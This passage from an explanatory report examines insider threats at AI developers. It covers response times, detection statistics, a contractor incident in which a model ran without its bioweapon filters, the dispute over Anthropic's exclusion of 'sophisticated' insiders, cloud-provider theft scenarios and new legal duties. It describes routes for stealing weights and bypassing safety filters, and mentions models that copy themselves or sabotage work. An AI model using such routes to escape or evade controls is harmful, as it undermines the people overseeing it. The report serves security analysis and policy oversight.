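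These targets are suggestions, and the right ones depend on how fast the damage happens. A thief who sends a terabyte of weights over a network at 100 kilobytes per second gets less than 0.04 per cent of the file in an hour, so responding within an hour is excellent. A thief with a fast drive can copy the whole file in about eight minutes, so an hour is too late and the company has to block the copy. A chatbot that gives ten million answers a day gives nearly 7,000 a minute, so each minute's delay in reversing a bad prompt change can affect thousands more answers.

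### Alarms and response times

A company should count blocked and detected attempts separately, because an insider can repeat an attempt that is blocked but not detected. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding and a 10 per cent chance of raising an alarm that ends the insider's access. In the other 80 per cent of cases nothing happens, and the insider tries again. Success and detection are equally likely on each attempt, so an insider who keeps trying has a 50 per cent chance of eventually succeeding. If every failed attempt raised an alarm, the insider would get only one attempt, with a 10 per cent chance of success. In general, if each attempt has a chance *s* of success and *d* of detection, a persistent insider's overall chance of success is *s* / (*s* + *d*).

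Response times can mislead if they are measured from when the company learned of a problem, not from when it began. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was running without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip in April 2026. But the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos was available through it for about two of them. If "several" means three, those 90 minutes were about 0.3 per cent of the time the route was open.

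Nobody took weights or reached customers' data. This may be Anthropic's account of the Discord group's use of Mythos, since both cases involved contractors, came to light in April and gave outsiders or contractors access to the model for about two weeks.

The incident took place on the same outside platforms where, according to the headline, 133 million contractor chats ran with the bioweapon filters off. A company that tests only its own offices and servers would miss both problems, so the exercises have to include its vendors.

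### What 30 clean tests prove

Suppose the company plants 30 false tickets and staff refuse every one. If staff would wrongly grant a share *p* of such requests, and the tests are independent, the chance of 30 refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^30. This is about 5 per cent when *p* is 9.5 per cent, so the company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 10 per cent. When staff pass every test, dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly this upper limit.

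| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

One failure in the 30 tests raises the limit to about 15 per cent. Even a 10 per cent failure rate is high when an attacker can choose whom to ask. If the attacker sends the same request to ten agents and nobody raises the alarm, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will grant it.

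Repeating a test is much more useful with people, whose responses vary, than with software. A server that rejects an unsigned prompt once will almost certainly reject it 30 times, so the company learns more by trying 30 different routes. Sending 30 test tickets to the same three agents reveals little about the other 200. The results also apply only to the tickets the testers wrote, and an insider who knows the team may write a more convincing one.

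Staff who fail a test should get help instead of a warning letter. Otherwise they will learn to hide their mistakes, and the company needs them to report real mistakes quickly.

### Outside reviews

Companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, because a list of weaknesses would help attackers. Anthropic's public history of its safety policy (2026) includes plans from October 2024 to have outside experts simulate insider attacks, to plant fake model weights as traps, and to test the physical security of its premises. These are the right tests, but Anthropic called the plans non-binding, and customers can't learn the test results from them.

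Delaney and colleagues propose a sensible compromise in which companies send regulators a confidential annex on insider threats. The annex would give the approximate number of employees and contractors at each level of access, including how many can use models with weaker safety filters. It would also report on penetration tests, some of which should assume an insider helped by a foreign intelligence service. The proposal works only if the regulator has staff who can judge what they receive. Because the proposal focuses on how dangerous a model is, a change to the system prompt alone would not require a new report. A regulator worried about tampering should therefore also ask for the results of prompt-change exercises.

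Outside reviewers can be frank about a company that gives them access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with access to unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that this part did not adequately support its conclusion. The part concerned AI that automates research, not insiders, but a similar review of insider controls would be more informative than more promises.

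### What the companies promise

The number of published policies is weak evidence of how secure the companies are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and notes that most efforts to manage AI risks remain voluntary. Security seems to vary widely between companies. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that a few very advanced companies might be starting on SL4 while others were still far below the SL2 to SL3 range she thought typical. This was one expert's informal estimate, and companies may have improved since.

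Anthropic makes the most detailed promises. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, it says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It also plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and models. This could catch a patient thief such as Linwei Ding much sooner, but Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as public targets, not hard commitments.

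Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry go further. Once AI can automate the work of top research teams, it wants every leading company to ensure that even malicious insiders with the highest access get little help in causing a catastrophe. The controls would cover contractors, the most privileged engineers and the chief executive. But Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations alone, because a careful company that stopped on its own might fall behind less careful ones.

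Other companies have said less. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, says that safeguards need to withstand malicious people inside the company as well as outside it. The aim is clear, but a customer can't learn from it how many people can reach the weights or who approves their access. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework describes example measures for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, but these are not aimed at dishonest technicians.

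xAI's most relevant promise is the one it made after the May 2025 incident, that employees would no longer be able to change Grok's prompt without review. It is narrow but easy to test, since an outside auditor could ask an engineer to try. Meta's position is clearest from the European rules it has declined to sign up to.

Comparing companies by the failures they admit would be unfair, because it would favor whichever company published the least. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had disclosed alarming information it didn't have to, and he still came away with a moderately better opinion of the company.

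### The dispute over "sophisticated" insiders

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is meant to stop attackers including criminal gangs and corporate espionage teams. The original version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, eight days before putting the standard into effect, Anthropic changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic describes this as a "minor revision" in its policy history.

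Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a "sophisticated" insider as any insider who has access to systems that process model weights, or who can request it for a limited time. The word is misleading, because the definition doesn't depend on skill. An on-call engineer who can ask for a two-hour session on an inference server counts as sophisticated. Just-in-time access makes such an engineer less dangerous, but the standard still excludes them. The exclusion therefore covers many of the maintenance staff who could do the most harm.

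Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes. It was concerned about a model helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. It thought this would require many people to get an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safety filters than through theft of the weights. It also thought the relatively few employees who could steal the weights added little to the risk.

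Critics replied that a stolen model could spread widely. They also noted that criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineer may not stop a gang with the engineer's password. The second objection is stronger, because Anthropic still promised protection against organised crime. The two-person rule for access to weights partly addresses it, since one stolen account shouldn't be enough. Some critics suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet the old one in time, but the timing alone doesn't prove this.

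In 2025, Anthropic said that protection against sophisticated insiders wasn't warranted. In its February 2026 risk report, it gave a blunter reason for leaving them out. Delaney and colleagues quote it as saying that such protection "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both statements can be true, but a customer should pay more attention to the 2026 one because it describes what Anthropic can do.

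Later in 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, extended the argument to cloud providers in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. He noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft host Claude in many data centres, and argued that an espionage team at one of them, with a senior executive's support, would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers and could extract the weights. Since Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams, he concluded that it was probably breaking its own policy. He put the chance that one of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 per cent. He didn't consider the choice especially reckless, but thought Anthropic should follow its policy as written.

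Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. He said he couldn't discuss particular partners. According to Habryka's summary of a later message, Clinton said the May exclusion addressed the concern.

Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was outside the policy's scope and doubted that executives would approve such a theft. He argued that "insider" can include people at other organisations and cited an official American definition. Habryka answered that almost everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the wider reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, instead of the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorised access to weights, and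 said he had understood "sophisticated" insiders to be people with that authorisation. He wasn't sure why the policy used different words.

The three readings have different consequences for a cloud technician who can reach the server but has no permission to access the weights:

| Who counts as a sophisticated insider | What Anthropic promised about the technician |
|---|---|
| Only Anthropic's own people with access to the systems, as Habryka read it | Protection, because the technician is an outsider |
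| Anyone with access to the systems, including suppliers' staff | Nothing, because the standard excludes the technician |
| Only people authorised to access the weights, as Karnofsky understood it | Protection, because the technician has no such authorisation |

Karnofsky was right that security specialists often count suppliers' staff as insiders. But if they are insiders, the policy's wording excludes far more people than he seems to have intended. On his own reading of the policy, Anthropic promised to stop people like the technician. He later wrote that he believed Anthropic was highly protected against them, which Habryka doubted, but added that he didn't know every detail of how it had checked its partners.

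A test could help settle that disagreement, which the policy's text alone can't do. With a cloud provider's consent, Anthropic could put dummy weights on a production server and give a skilled team a manager's help and a weekend in the building to try to steal them. An outside reviewer would then report whether the team succeeded.

Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, though he had also come to think the policy was too specific. Version 3.0, from February 2026, was a complete rewrite. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The new approach relies more on arguments about risk and less on fixed lists of controls. Version 3.4 mentions malicious employees and "other insiders" but doesn't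 define an insider or say whether a cloud provider's technician is one.

Anthropic now promises to keep its practices in line with its published risk reports, or to track and report significant changes. Compared with the old policy, this makes it easier to weaken a control but harder to do so without telling anyone. The policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. A full outside review of a risk report is required only if either the report covers a model that can automate AI research and its public version omits important information, or the trust that helps oversee the company requests one.

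### Legal duties and the White House accord

California's AI transparency law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally, and how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon be killed or badly hurt. New York has passed a very similar law, the RAISE Act.

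Delaney and colleagues point out that these laws require companies to follow their own plans but set no minimum standard for those plans. A company can therefore comply by promising little about insiders and keeping that promise. The laws are still useful because they let regulators enforce the promises companies publish.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect against insider threats, including models that try to copy themselves or sabotage the company's work, and must describe all their security measures to the EU's AI Office. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity. Following the code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission is due to start enforcing them in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the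 code in 2025, and xAI signed the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, so it must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers Meta too. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and neither deadline had passed as of 5 December.

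The deadlines are awkward because the companies have to hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The standards should require auditors to run exercises as well as read policies. An auditor who checked only the paperwork for Microsoft's digital escorts would have found people with security clearances and training. Giving the escorts one harmless script with a suspicious command in it would have shown whether they could recognise an attack.
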